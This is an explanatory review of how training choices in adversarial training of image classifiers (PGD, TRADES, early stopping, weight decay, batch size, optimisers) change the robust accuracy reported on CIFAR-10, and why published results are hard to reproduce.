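# Reproducibility of adversarial training: how small changes in the training setup alter reported robustness

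## How adversarial training works and what it means to reproduce it

Adversarial training is a way to make a neural network harder to fool by training it on inputs that an algorithm has altered, within a fixed limit, to raise the network's error. In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) followed one of the strongest published recipes, and their model classified 59.92% of test images correctly under attack. The DeepMind researchers who published the recipe had reported 63.58%, and a careful check of code, architecture and settings did not close the gap.

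### Adversarial examples and the measure of robustness

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that a model gives the wrong answer. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates this with a picture of a panda that a network labels correctly and a copy that looks identical to a person but that the network labels wrongly. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found such changes by maximising a network's prediction error, and showed that the same change could also mislead a second network trained on different images. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, then introduced a fast way to produce these inputs and found that training on them lowered the test error of a network that reads handwritten digits.

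A threat model specifies what the attacker knows and which changes the attacker may make, including how large they can be. In the most common threat model for small images, the attacker knows everything about the network and may change each colour value by at most 8/255. Image files store colour values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and training code usually rescales them to run from 0 to 1, so the limit is eight levels up or down. In symbols, the change $\delta$ (one number per colour value) must satisfy $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$, where the ℓ∞ norm $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute value of any entry in $\delta$, and $\varepsilon = 8/255$. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, defend limits of this kind because changes within them should not alter an image's true label. They concede that resistance to such changes is necessary for robustness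 but is only part of it.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under every change the threat model allows, so an image doesn't count if even one allowed change causes an error. Nobody can compute robust accuracy exactly for a network of useful size (the problem is NP-hard even for networks with one layer), so researchers run an attack and count the images on which it fails. This gives an upper bound, because a better attack may lower the count.

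Most published figures concern CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 colour images in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. One percentage point is 100 test images, so the shortfall in the 2023 rebuild is 366 images. The networks are mostly Wide ResNets, which Zagoruyko and Komodakis introduced in *Wide Residual Networks* (2016). A residual network (ResNet) consists of blocks that each add a correction to their input instead of replacing it, and the wide version has fewer blocks with more channels in each. The name WRN-28-10 means that the network has 28 convolutional layers and blocks 10 times as wide as those in the original thin design. Debenedetti and colleagues give 36 million parameters for WRN-28-10 and 266 million for WRN-70-16, the size in their failed rebuild.

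### The min-max objective and PGD

Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters to make its average loss small. Adversarial training does the same for the worst loss the attacker can cause on each image. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

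Here $x$ is an image and $y$ its correct label, both drawn from the data distribution $D$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over $D$. The network's parameters, or weights, are $\theta$. The set $S$ contains the changes $\delta$ that the threat model allows. $L$ is the loss, normally the cross-entropy, which grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is the training.

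Neither half has an exact solution in practice. For the inner half Mądry and colleagues use projected gradient descent, or PGD, which in spite of its name climbs the loss:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

The altered image after $t$ steps is $x^t$, and $x^0$ is a random point within the limit. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ has one entry for each colour value, which is positive if raising that value would raise the loss. The function sgn keeps only the sign of each entry, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The projection $\Pi$ moves any value outside the permitted range to the nearest permitted value.

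If a colour value is 120/255 in the original image and the limit is 8/255, the permitted range runs from 112/255 to 128/255. If the random start puts the value at 127/255 and the gradient there is positive, a step of 2/255 takes it to 129/255, and the projection brings it back to 128/255. If the gradient were negative, the step would take the value to 125/255, and the projection would leave it unchanged. The step depends only on the gradient's sign. All 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image move in this way at once, and the gradient is then recomputed at the new image for the next step.

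Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network with seven steps of 2/255. Together these can change a pixel value by at most 14/255, slightly less than the 16/255 between the two ends of the allowed range. Many later recipes use ten steps, which is enough to cross the full range.

An attack that follows gradients can stop at a local maximum, where no small adjustment increases the loss although a more damaging change exists elsewhere. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. They found many separate maxima with nearly equal losses and no outliers, and conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. They justify the outer half with Danskin's theorem, under which the gradient of the loss at the worst-case input is also a valid direction for improving $\theta$. The theorem's conditions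 do not strictly hold, because the networks contain functions with kinks and PGD finds only approximate maxima. The case for the method therefore rests on the empirical finding that the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training. In practice, each training step runs PGD on a batch of images with the weights fixed, then updates the weights once on the altered images.

### TRADES

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) splits a model's robust error (100% minus its robust accuracy) into two parts. Natural error is the share of inputs the model gets wrong without any attack. Boundary error is the share it gets right but which lie so close to a decision boundary that an allowed change can move them across it. Reducing one part can increase the other. In the paper's toy example, the inputs are numbers between 0 and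 1, and the correct label flips at every interval of $\varepsilon$. A classifier that labels every input correctly has no natural error, but an attacker can make it misclassify any input, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same label is wrong on half the inputs, with or without an attack, so its robust error is 50%.

Their training method, TRADES, has a term for each part:

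$$\min_{f}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[L(f(x),y) + \beta\,\max_{\delta\in S} \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x),\, f(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

$f(x)$ is the list of probabilities that the network assigns to the classes. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one such list is from another and is zero when they match. The first term is the ordinary loss on unaltered images. The second penalizes predictions that change under attack, regardless of the correct label. The weight $\beta$, which Zhang and colleagues write as $1/\lambda$, controls the tradeoff between clean accuracy and robustness. With a small network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10, they raised $\beta$ from 0.1 to 1 and then to 5. Robust accuracy against 20 steps of PGD rose from 26.53% to 44.68% and then to 50.64%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.31% to 87.01% and then to 81.72%.

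Two smaller details matter when writing the code. At the original image the divergence is zero, its lowest possible value, so its gradient is also zero and PGD from that point would never move. Zhang and colleagues therefore begin by adding Gaussian noise scaled by 0.001. The divergence is also asymmetric, so exchanging its two arguments generally changes its value. Debenedetti and colleagues write the prediction for the unaltered image first, while Zhang and colleagues allow either order. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) write it second. Readers can only confirm which order a group ran by checking its code.

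### Weak attacks and AutoAttack

An attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so the measured score depends on the attack. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had 56.1% accuracy against the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step of size $\varepsilon$. Its accuracy was 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty.

Far larger errors come from gradient masking, in which the gradient gives an attack no useful direction even though adversarial examples exist nearby. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference and found that seven depended on masking. Its attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly. Mądry and colleagues' version of adversarial training was among the exceptions, which helps to explain why so much later work builds on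 it.

Plain PGD can fail even without deliberate masking. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, blame its fixed step size, which doesn't suit every model, and the cross-entropy loss. When a network gives the correct label a probability very close to 1, the gradient of this loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and the attack stalls. Multiplying the network's raw output scores by a large constant is enough to cause this without changing any of the network's decisions.

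Their remedy, AutoAttack, consists of four attacks with settings fixed in advance, and an image counts as lost if any of the four succeeds:

- a version of PGD that halves its own step size when progress slows, with the cross-entropy loss;
- the same version of PGD with a loss that rescaling the output scores cannot affect;
- FAB, which minimises the size of the change needed to alter the decision;
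- Square Attack, a random search that uses the output scores and no gradients.

AutoAttack needs a variety of attacks because a model can withstand one and fail against another. One model in Croce and Hein's study classified 89.48% of test images correctly under the cross-entropy attack and 0% under an attack that used a different loss. Across 49 models without random components, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but one, and the difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 of them. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence and do not claim that no stronger attack exists.

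### The parts of a recipe

A recipe is everything that goes into training a model. The recipe for an ordinary image classifier already includes the network and its activation function, the images and the random crops and flips applied to them, the loss, the optimiser, the learning rate and its schedule, the batch size and the number of epochs (passes through the training data). It also includes weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero at each training step, any averaging of the weights over time, and a rule for choosing which checkpoint, or saved set of weights, to keep.

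Adversarial training adds settings for the limit on changes to the input during training, the number of attack steps, the step size, the starting point, the loss that the attack maximises and the batch normalisation mode during the attack. TRADES also adds $\beta$. Choosing a checkpoint by robust accuracy requires a separate attack with its own settings. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, compared the settings used in 21 papers, and some of the entries below for the two older recipes come from their comparison.

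| Setting (CIFAR-10) | Mądry and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues, TRADES | Gowal and colleagues, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | ResNet, ten times wider | WRN-34-10 | WRN-28-10 |
| Batch size | 128 | 128 | 128 |
| Weight decay | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.0005 |
| Limit in training | 8/255 | 0.031 (about 7.9/255) | 8/255 |
| Attack steps | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| Step size | 2/255 | 0.007 (about 1.8/255) | 2/255 |
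| Starting point | random within the limit | image plus slight Gaussian noise | random within the limit |
| Loss in the attack | cross-entropy | divergence from the clean prediction | cross-entropy |

The least obvious item is batch normalisation, which is common in image networks and rescales the signals inside the network using an average and a variance. In train mode, a batch normalisation layer computes both from the current batch and blends them into a running record. In eval mode, it uses the running record without changing it. Programmers usually choose train mode for training and eval mode for testing, but the attack inside adversarial training is a kind of test in the middle of training, so either mode is possible. If the attack runs in train mode, statistics from every half-finished adversarial image enter the running record, which the finished network uses at test time.

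Mądry and colleagues used train mode during the attack, and Zhang and colleagues used eval mode. Pang and colleagues trained six architectures both ways and recommend eval mode, which raised clean accuracy by 0.89 to 1.91 percentage points and changed robust accuracy under AutoAttack by at most 0.34 points in either direction.

The attack also makes training slow. Each attack step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, as much computation as a full step of ordinary training. With ten attack steps and the weight update, each batch needs eleven forward and eleven backward passes, which is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' remark that adversarial training is typically more than ten times slower. The computing time discourages repeated runs. Debenedetti and colleagues judged it impractical to run each recipe several times and give no confidence intervals.

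A small difference in settings can spread in more ways in adversarial training than in ordinary training. The current weights determine the altered images, those images determine the next weights, and the cycle repeats for tens of thousands of steps, so changing the attack amounts to changing the training data. Gowal and colleagues changed only the loss that the training attack maximises, replacing cross-entropy with a margin loss (the gap between the correct label's score and the highest score among the other labels). Robust accuracy fell from 50.80% to 48.79% under a strong set of attacks but rose from 53.87% to 54.72% under 40 steps of PGD. A group that ran only the PGD test would have adopted the change as an improvement.

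### Checkpoints, re-runs and rebuilds

When researchers ask whether a robustness result is reproducible, they may have any of three questions in mind.

Another group can verify a model's reported robustness by downloading the saved weights and running an attack on them, without any training. When the attacks are of similar strength, the scores agree closely. Gowal and colleagues measured 53.38% robust accuracy with their own set of attacks on a model that scores 53.42% under AutoAttack. Croce and colleagues independently perform this check on models submitted to RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models. A confirmed score establishes the robustness of one set of weights, but not whether anyone could train another model like it.

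A re-run repeats the training with the original authors' code, data and settings. Croce and Hein did this for models whose weights they could not obtain. Some variation in the score is normal, because random numbers decide the initial weights, the order of the images and the starting points of the attack. Gowal and colleagues trained their baseline ten times and obtained a robust accuracy of 50.80% ± 0.23. A re-run also carries over every setting in the code, including any that the paper omits or states differently. For example, the TRADES paper gives 100 epochs for its main CIFAR-10 network, but Pang and colleagues found that the original code stops at the 76th.

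A rebuild uses newly written code that follows the published description, so it is the only one of these tests that can reveal a gap in the description. Some rebuilds succeed. Gowal and colleagues, working in a different software framework, reached 52.91% compared with an earlier group's 53.38%, and 59.45% compared with another group's 59.47%. When a rebuild falls short, the cause may be a setting missing from the description, a mistake in the new code or an unlucky random seed, and the score alone is not enough to tell which. An unlucky seed seems the least likely explanation for the 3.66-point shortfall in 2023, if the ± 0.23 of the ten baseline runs is any guide, though those runs used a much smaller network and a simpler recipe.

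## Early stopping and the gains of later methods

The rule for choosing a checkpoint can change reported robust accuracy by more than the gains reported for most new training methods. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) questioned a series of published gains on this basis. They found that plain PGD training, the method of Mądry and colleagues, did about as well as TRADES when stopped at the right point.

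### Robust overfitting

Adversarial training differs from ordinary image classifier training, where accuracy on test data usually keeps improving or levels off, so researchers can train for as long as they like and keep the last weights. The main CIFAR-10 run of Rice and colleagues lasted 200 epochs and used a Wide ResNet, ten-step PGD and the usual perturbation limit of 8/255. The learning rate, which scales each update to the weights, started at 0.1 and fell tenfold at epochs 100 and 150.

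Training looks normal for the first 100 epochs. Then the learning rate drops, the smaller updates let the weights settle, and robust accuracy on the test images jumps to a peak of 56.8%. After that, the loss on attacked training images keeps falling, but robust accuracy on attacked test images declines, averaging 48.6% over the last five epochs. (Rice and colleagues report these results as robust error, 43.2% and 51.4%.) They named this decline, here 8.2 percentage points, robust overfitting.

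The training loss kept falling while robustness declined, and clean accuracy on the test images rose slightly, from 86.1% at the most robust checkpoint to 86.6% at the end. A programmer would normally watch both quantities, but the decline can be detected only by attacking images outside the training set.

Robust accuracy also fell on other datasets, from 61.0% to 54.4% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and from 28.1% to 21.4% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten. Models trained with smoother learning rate schedules had smoother accuracy curves but still overfitted, and their peak robust accuracy was lower. Rice and colleagues also tried the standard remedies for overfitting on a smaller network, tuning each one and training to the end. Of the remedies that used no extra data, Cutout, which blanks out a patch of each training image, did best, with 51.2% robust accuracy,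 compared with 53.1% for early stopping.

### The comparison with TRADES

Zhang and colleagues reported 56.6% robust accuracy for TRADES against a 20-step PGD attack, and researchers generally saw this as a large improvement over plain PGD training. Rice and colleagues ran the same attack on their best plain PGD checkpoint and measured 57.7%. They also re-ran the public TRADES code with the longer schedule of Mądry and colleagues, and tested both methods with their own, slightly stronger version of PGD.

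| Model and checkpoint | Attack from the TRADES code | Attack of Rice and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES, as originally reported | 56.6% | – |
| TRADES re-run, best on test data | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| TRADES re-run, end of training | – | 49.4% |
| Plain PGD, best on test data | 57.7% | 56.8% |
| Plain PGD, end of training | – | 48.6% |

Under the stronger attack, the best TRADES checkpoint beats the last PGD checkpoint by 6.4 points. Plain PGD leads by 1.8 points when both methods use their best checkpoint, and TRADES leads by 0.8 when both use their last. The 6.4-point gain comes mostly from stopping early, but a reader who saw only that comparison would credit it to the TRADES loss.

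The paper's abstract extends the conclusion to "virtually all recent algorithmic improvements", but its numerical comparison is with TRADES, so the evidence for the wider claim is weaker. Rice and colleagues also give the network as WRN-28-10 and call it the architecture used for TRADES, whereas Zhang and colleagues used WRN-34-10.

The result was also odd because the TRADES code already stopped early. It ends training at epoch 76 instead of 100, one epoch after the learning rate drops. When Rice and colleagues ran it for all 100 epochs, the checkpoint just after the drop was the best of the run. Early stopping can therefore explain why TRADES had beaten older PGD models that trained to the end, but not why plain PGD with early stopping should overtake a TRADES model that had also stopped early.

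Pang and colleagues noticed this, and also that the PGD model of Rice and colleagues was more robust than the original one of Mądry and colleagues even without early stopping (48.6% at the end of training, compared with 45.8% in the original paper, though the attacks and networks differed). The stopping point alone could not explain this gap, and Pang and colleagues found that the codebases also differed in weight decay, the starting point of the attack and the batch normalisation mode.

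### Choosing on test data or validation data

Choosing the best checkpoint on test data inflates the reported accuracy, because every measured accuracy depends partly on luck. Suppose two checkpoints are equally robust, but one happens to do better on the 10,000 test images. The researcher reports the higher score, but the advantage would disappear on fresh images. Saving more checkpoints creates more chances for such luck. To avoid this, the researcher can choose the checkpoint that does best on a validation set, a group of images held out from both training and testing, and then measure it once on the test images, so luck in the selection doesn't carry over into the reported figure.

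To measure the effect of choosing a checkpoint on test data, Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images and trained a small network, a version of ResNet-18. The checkpoint that did best on the held-out images scored 53.1% on the test set, and the one that did best on the test set scored 53.3%. Choosing on test data therefore added only 0.2 points in this run, much less than the 8.2-point gap between the best and last checkpoints. Some later papers, however, report gains of about 0.2 points. The main comparison with TRADES used test data to choose the checkpoint for both methods, so the inflation probably mostly cancels out.

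The choice of checkpoint matters more when robust accuracy varies widely between epochs. Rice and colleagues also trained with 500,000 extra images that a separate classifier had labelled. Over the last five epochs, robust accuracy averaged 52.9% with a standard deviation of 4.32 points, while the best checkpoint reached 59.8%. Sampling error on 10,000 images is only about half a point, so most of this variation must reflect real differences between the weights at different epochs. Someone who repeated the run and stopped at the same epoch number could easily get a much weaker model. A usable description of the training setup has to include the rule for selecting a checkpoint, and the attack and images that rule relies on.

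### The reply from DeepMind

Gowal and colleagues tested the claim about TRADES by using early stopping for both TRADES and plain PGD training. Throughout training, they attacked 1,024 validation images with 40 steps of PGD and kept the weights that did best. They then evaluated the chosen model with a much stronger set of attacks. On CIFAR-10 alone, TRADES reached 51.91% robust accuracy and plain PGD training reached 50.80 ± 0.23%. With 500,000 additional images, TRADES reached 59.45% and plain PGD training reached 58.41 ± 0.25%. They concluded, contrary to Rice and colleagues, that TRADES remains better when both methods stop early.

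The PGD figures are averages over ten runs, while each TRADES figure comes from whichever of two runs did better on validation data. If the ± values are standard deviations and TRADES varies by a similar amount, taking the better of two runs adds less than 0.15 points on average, so most of the gap of just over one point remains.

The choice of attack probably matters more. Gowal and colleagues also tested the CIFAR-10 models with a weaker attack, 40 steps of PGD with a margin loss, and measured nearly equal robust accuracy for plain PGD training (53.87%) and TRADES (53.85%). TRADES led only under the stronger attacks. Rice and colleagues relied on PGD with 20 steps or fewer, so their finding of no advantage for TRADES is compatible with a real advantage of about one percentage point.

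Some of that advantage reflects a different balance between robust and clean accuracy. In the runs on CIFAR-10 alone, TRADES had a clean accuracy of 82.74%, compared with 84.85 ± 1.20% for plain PGD. When Gowal and colleagues raised the limit on changes to the images during PGD training from 8/255 to 9.6/255, but still tested at 8/255, robust accuracy rose to 51.81%, almost level with TRADES. With the additional images, PGD trained with the higher limit was 0.68 points behind TRADES.

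Pang and colleagues trained plain PGD and TRADES with matching settings and tested them with AutoAttack. Across six such pairs, which varied the network, the weight decay and the batch normalisation mode, TRADES scored 0.96 to 2.22 points higher than PGD. But when they gave each method the weight decay and batch normalisation mode from its own group's code, PGD scored 52.19% and TRADES 51.54%. Rice and colleagues had also found PGD ahead, and this result suggests that their PGD model scored higher because of settings other than the training method.

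I would not read the later results as a refutation of the 2020 paper's main point.

Rice and colleagues showed that using different stopping rules for different methods can create a gap of several points between them, and none of the replies contradicts this. But the evidence from Rice and colleagues is too weak to show that the TRADES loss adds nothing. Under strong attacks and equal settings, the loss seems to raise robust accuracy by one or two points and lower clean accuracy somewhat.

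### Robust overfitting since 2020

More training data can remove the problem. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) trained WRN-28-10 networks with TRADES and added images generated by a diffusion model. Without generated images, the best epoch on validation data was 86 of 400, and robust accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 54.57% at that point to 44.89% at the end. With 100,000 generated images the drop was 5.43 points, and with 500,000 there was no drop. Early stopping matters much less for recipes of this kind, and longer training improves them.

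The cause is still in dispute. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* compares the best and last checkpoints image by image and attributes the decline to the model memorising noise in the training data.

*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) argues that this noise distorts the decision boundary, leaving some test images too close to it. The network still classifies these images correctly when they are unaltered, which fits the steady clean accuracy that Rice and colleagues observed. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) seeks an explanation in the features that a network learns for each class, and lists earlier proposals that attribute overfitting to label noise or the losses of particular training examples. It also finds that overfitting is worse at larger perturbation limits and fairly mild at 2/255.

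Several recent papers report results for both the best and the last checkpoint, and the ranking of methods can easily change between the two. In *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into weight updates. On WRN-34-10, the standard optimiser SGD beat AdamW by 44.11% to 42.47% at the best checkpoint, but lost by 37.23% to 41.38% at the last. The researchers recommend early stopping on validation data and acknowledge that their own selection procedure may have introduced some bias.

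In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a method called BETA-AT performs about as well as its rivals at the best checkpoint, chosen on validation data, and clearly better at the last, because it avoids robust overfitting. Early stopping therefore removes most of its advantage. Other recent methods show almost no decline between the two checkpoints. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) reports AutoAttack scores of 51.00% at the best checkpoint and 50.71% at the last for its own method, RPAT++, and 50.72% and 50.70% for its main competitor, ReBAT. The lead of RPAT++ shrinks from 0.28 points to 0.01.

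Papers still differ in how they choose the best checkpoint. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) bases early stopping on attacked validation images. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) reports both checkpoints and defines the best as the epoch with the highest robustness against PGD-10. This definition does not specify whether the images come from the validation or test set.

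## Weight decay and other overlooked settings: the 2020 audit

The disagreement over TRADES led Pang and colleagues to check how other groups had trained their models. They collected the settings used for 21 adversarial training methods from the papers or the code. The settings differed even among groups that used the same network on the same dataset.

| Setting | Values across the 21 methods |
|---|---|
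| Weight decay | 0.0001 (4 methods), 0.0002 (9), 0.0005 (8) |
| Batch size | 128 (11 methods), 256 (5), other values from 32 to 200 (5) |
| Starting or peak learning rate | 0.1 (14 methods), other values from 0.01 to 0.3 (7) |
| Length of training | 30 to 300 epochs |
| Early stopping of training | 2 methods |
| Warm-up of the learning rate or the attack limit | 4 methods |

Researchers know that larger networks are usually more robust, so they take care to compare methods on the same network. They pay much less attention to weight decay. A value of 0.0005 is common in ordinary deep learning, but Pang and colleagues think 0.0002 spread through adversarial training because Mądry and colleagues had used it.

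### One change at a time

The experiments start from a default recipe based on that of Rice and colleagues. It uses plain PGD training and SGD with momentum, with a batch size of 128, a learning rate of 0.1 and weight decay of 0.0005. Batch normalisation stays in train mode during the attack. Training lasts 110 epochs, and the learning rate falls tenfold at epoch 100 and again at epoch 105.

Pang and colleagues then changed one setting, retrained the network on CIFAR-10 without extra data, and kept the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under PGD-10. They measured robust accuracy using PGD-10 with five restarts and, in most tests, also AutoAttack. Most runs used ResNet-18 or WRN-34-10.

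This design makes it easy to identify what caused a difference and keeps the number of compute-heavy training runs manageable. However, it cannot show whether the best value of one setting depends on the value of another, though several of the results suggest that it does.

### Weight decay

Weight decay adds a penalty for large weights to the training loss:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|\theta\|_2^2$$

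Here $\|\theta\|_2^2$ is the sum of the squared weights, and $\lambda$ is the number that papers report as weight decay. The gradient of the penalty is $\lambda\theta$, so every training step pulls each weight towards zero in proportion to its size.

The small difference between a weight decay of 0.0001 and 0.0005 accumulates over tens of thousands of steps. With a learning rate of 0.1 and the usual momentum of 0.9, weight decay shrinks a weight by a fraction of about $\lambda$ per step. At 0.0005, a weight with no other gradient acting on it would halve in about 1,400 steps, or three and a half epochs. At 0.0001, it would take almost 18 epochs.

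Pang and colleagues trained two networks with each of the three common values and left everything else at the default:

| Network | Weight decay | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | 0.0001 | 85.87% | 49.45% | 46.43% |
| WRN-34-10 | 0.0002 | 86.14% | 52.08% | 48.72% |
| WRN-34-10 | 0.0005 | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |
| WRN-34-20 | 0.0001 | 86.21% | 49.74% | 47.58% |
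| WRN-34-20 | 0.0002 | 86.73% | 51.39% | 49.03% |
| WRN-34-20 | 0.0005 | 86.97% | 57.57% | 53.26% |

On WRN-34-10, raising weight decay from the lowest to the highest value increases robust accuracy by 7.15 points under PGD-10 and 5.76 points under AutoAttack. The loss of more than 7% reported in the paper's abstract is the PGD-10 figure. Clean accuracy varies by only 0.27 points, so someone tuning weight decay on unaltered images would have no reason to prefer one value to another.

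Doubling the width of the network matters much less than weight decay. It roughly quadruples the number of weights, but at a weight decay of 0.0005 it raises accuracy under AutoAttack by only 1.07 points. The narrower network with a weight decay of 0.0005 scores more than three points higher than the wider one with 0.0002.

*Learning Diverse-Structured Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2021), from another group, reports a similar sensitivity in a different architecture, DS-Net, which combines several types of block in parallel and learns how much weight to give each. Its robust accuracy under 20 steps of PGD was 48.28% at a weight decay of 0.0003, 49.69% at 0.0004, 54.14% at 0.0005, 52.67% at 0.0006 and 49.69% at 0.0007. The peak is at the value Pang and colleagues recommend, but it is surprisingly narrow. The figures are averages with no measure of spread, so the exact shape of the curve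 is uncertain.

### Why weight decay might help

Pang and colleagues observed that networks with low weight decay learn faster at first and start to overfit earlier. The researchers kept the best checkpoint of every run, so the low scores do not simply come from overfitted final weights. Early overfitting could still lower the best score, because a network that overfits before the learning rate drops at epoch 100 cannot benefit fully from the drop.

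To test whether the timing of overfitting explains the effect of weight decay on robustness, they lowered the learning rate at epochs 40 and 45 in the runs with weight decay of 0.0001 and 0.0002, just before overfitting began. These networks reached the same clean accuracy as the network trained with 0.0005 but were still less robust, so the timing of overfitting can explain only part of the effect.

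Their other proposed explanation is that stronger weight decay widens margins, the distances between images and the nearest decision boundary. They moved a test image both in the direction of a PGD-10 perturbation and in a random direction, and mapped where the network's prediction became wrong. The region of correct predictions was larger with weight decay of 0.0005. This describes the network's robustness more than it explains it, because a network with wider margins almost by definition resists small changes. The maps don't show why stronger weight decay should widen the margins.

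Later experiments support the link between weight decay and overfitting. In *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani (2022) trained WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with a range of weight decay values. With low weight decay, robust accuracy on validation images stopped rising steadily towards the end of training. High weight decay removed the overfitting, but it also kept the network from fitting the attacked training images, which reduced robustness. The best fixed value, 0.00089, was a compromise that still allowed some overfitting.

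### The other settings

Apart from weight decay, the most harmful changes were switching to the Adam or AdamW optimiser and using a large batch without adjusting the learning rate. The table shows, in percentage points, how each change affected the accuracy of the default WRN-34-10 model, which was 86.07% on clean data, 56.60% under PGD-10 and 52.19% under AutoAttack.

| Change from the default | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
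|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay 0.0001 | −0.20 | −7.15 | −5.76 |
| Adam | −5.07 | −4.06 | −5.67 |
| AdamW | −5.35 | −6.28 | −6.40 |
| Batch size 512, same learning rate | +0.22 | −6.43 | – |
| Batch size 512, learning rate × 4 | +0.40 | −1.11 | – |
| Fewer attack steps early in training (3 variants) | +2.18 to +2.74 | −1.11 to −0.19 | −2.75 to −2.00 |
| Label smoothing, 0.1 to 0.4 | −0.11 to +0.12 | +0.28 to +1.03 | +0.51 to +0.81 |
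| Softplus instead of ReLU | +0.53 | −0.16 | +0.51 |
| Batch normalisation in eval mode | +1.31 | −0.56 | −0.26 |
| Warm-up (6 variants) | +0.28 to +0.66 | −0.95 to 0.00 | −0.49 to −0.06 |

**Batch size.** A batch of 512 images gives a quarter as many weight updates per epoch as a batch of 128. A common remedy, the linear scaling rule, multiplies the learning rate by the same factor as the batch size. On WRN-34-10, it recovered most of the robust accuracy lost at 512, and at 256 it cut the drop under PGD-10 from 3.70 points to 0.51. It hardly helped at 64, where robust accuracy stayed 1.74 points below the default.

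Weight decay may partly explain this. It shrinks the weights at each update in proportion to the learning rate. A larger batch means fewer updates per epoch, so the weights shrink less over an epoch if the learning rate stays the same. Raising the learning rate according to the scaling rule restores the original amount of shrinkage. Relative to the default, the rule gives a learning rate of 0.2 for a batch size of 256, but of the five published methods with that batch size, four used 0.1 and one used 0.05.

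**Optimiser.** Three variants of SGD came within 0.54 points of the default under AutoAttack, while Adam and AdamW were several points worse. *Learning Diverse-Structured Networks for Adversarial Robustness* reports a larger gap. SGD reached 54.14% accuracy under 20-step PGD, while Adam and three related optimisers reached 37.46% to 41.12%.

The comparison is probably unfair to AdamW. Pang and colleagues report a single learning rate for it, 0.0001. At each step, AdamW shrinks the weights by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the weight decay. If weight decay stayed at 0.0005, it shrank the weights by only about 0.2% over the whole run. In that case, the test cannot separate the effect of the optimiser from the effect of having almost no weight decay.

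**Shortened attacks.** Some methods begin training with weaker adversarial examples by ending the attack soon after it succeeds. Pang and colleagues tried three versions of this schedule. Clean accuracy rose by more than two points and PGD-10 accuracy fell only slightly, but accuracy under AutoAttack fell by 2.00 to 2.75 points.

**Label smoothing.** In ordinary training, the target probability for the correct class is 1. Label smoothing lowers this target slightly and divides the remainder among the classes. A moderate amount improved AutoAttack accuracy by 0.81 points on WRN-34-10 and 0.73 on ResNet-18. On WRN-34-10, PGD-10 accuracy kept rising up to the strongest smoothing, but AutoAttack accuracy peaked at a smoothing level of 0.2. This divergence calls for caution because label smoothing can cause gradient masking. Pang and colleagues therefore also ran PGD with 1,000 steps on ResNet-18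 and found smaller gains, of about half a point or less when the attack used a margin-based loss.

ReLU, the usual activation function, replaces negative inputs with zero and has a kink at that point, while Softplus is a smooth approximation of it. Softplus improved PGD-10 accuracy on ResNet-18 by 0.72 points, but on WRN-34-10 it improved accuracy under only one of the two attacks. For four other functions, Pang and colleagues had to lower weight decay to 0.00005 because the networks performed much worse at the default value. A group that changed only the activation function would have wrongly attributed the poor results to the function rather than to the weight decay.

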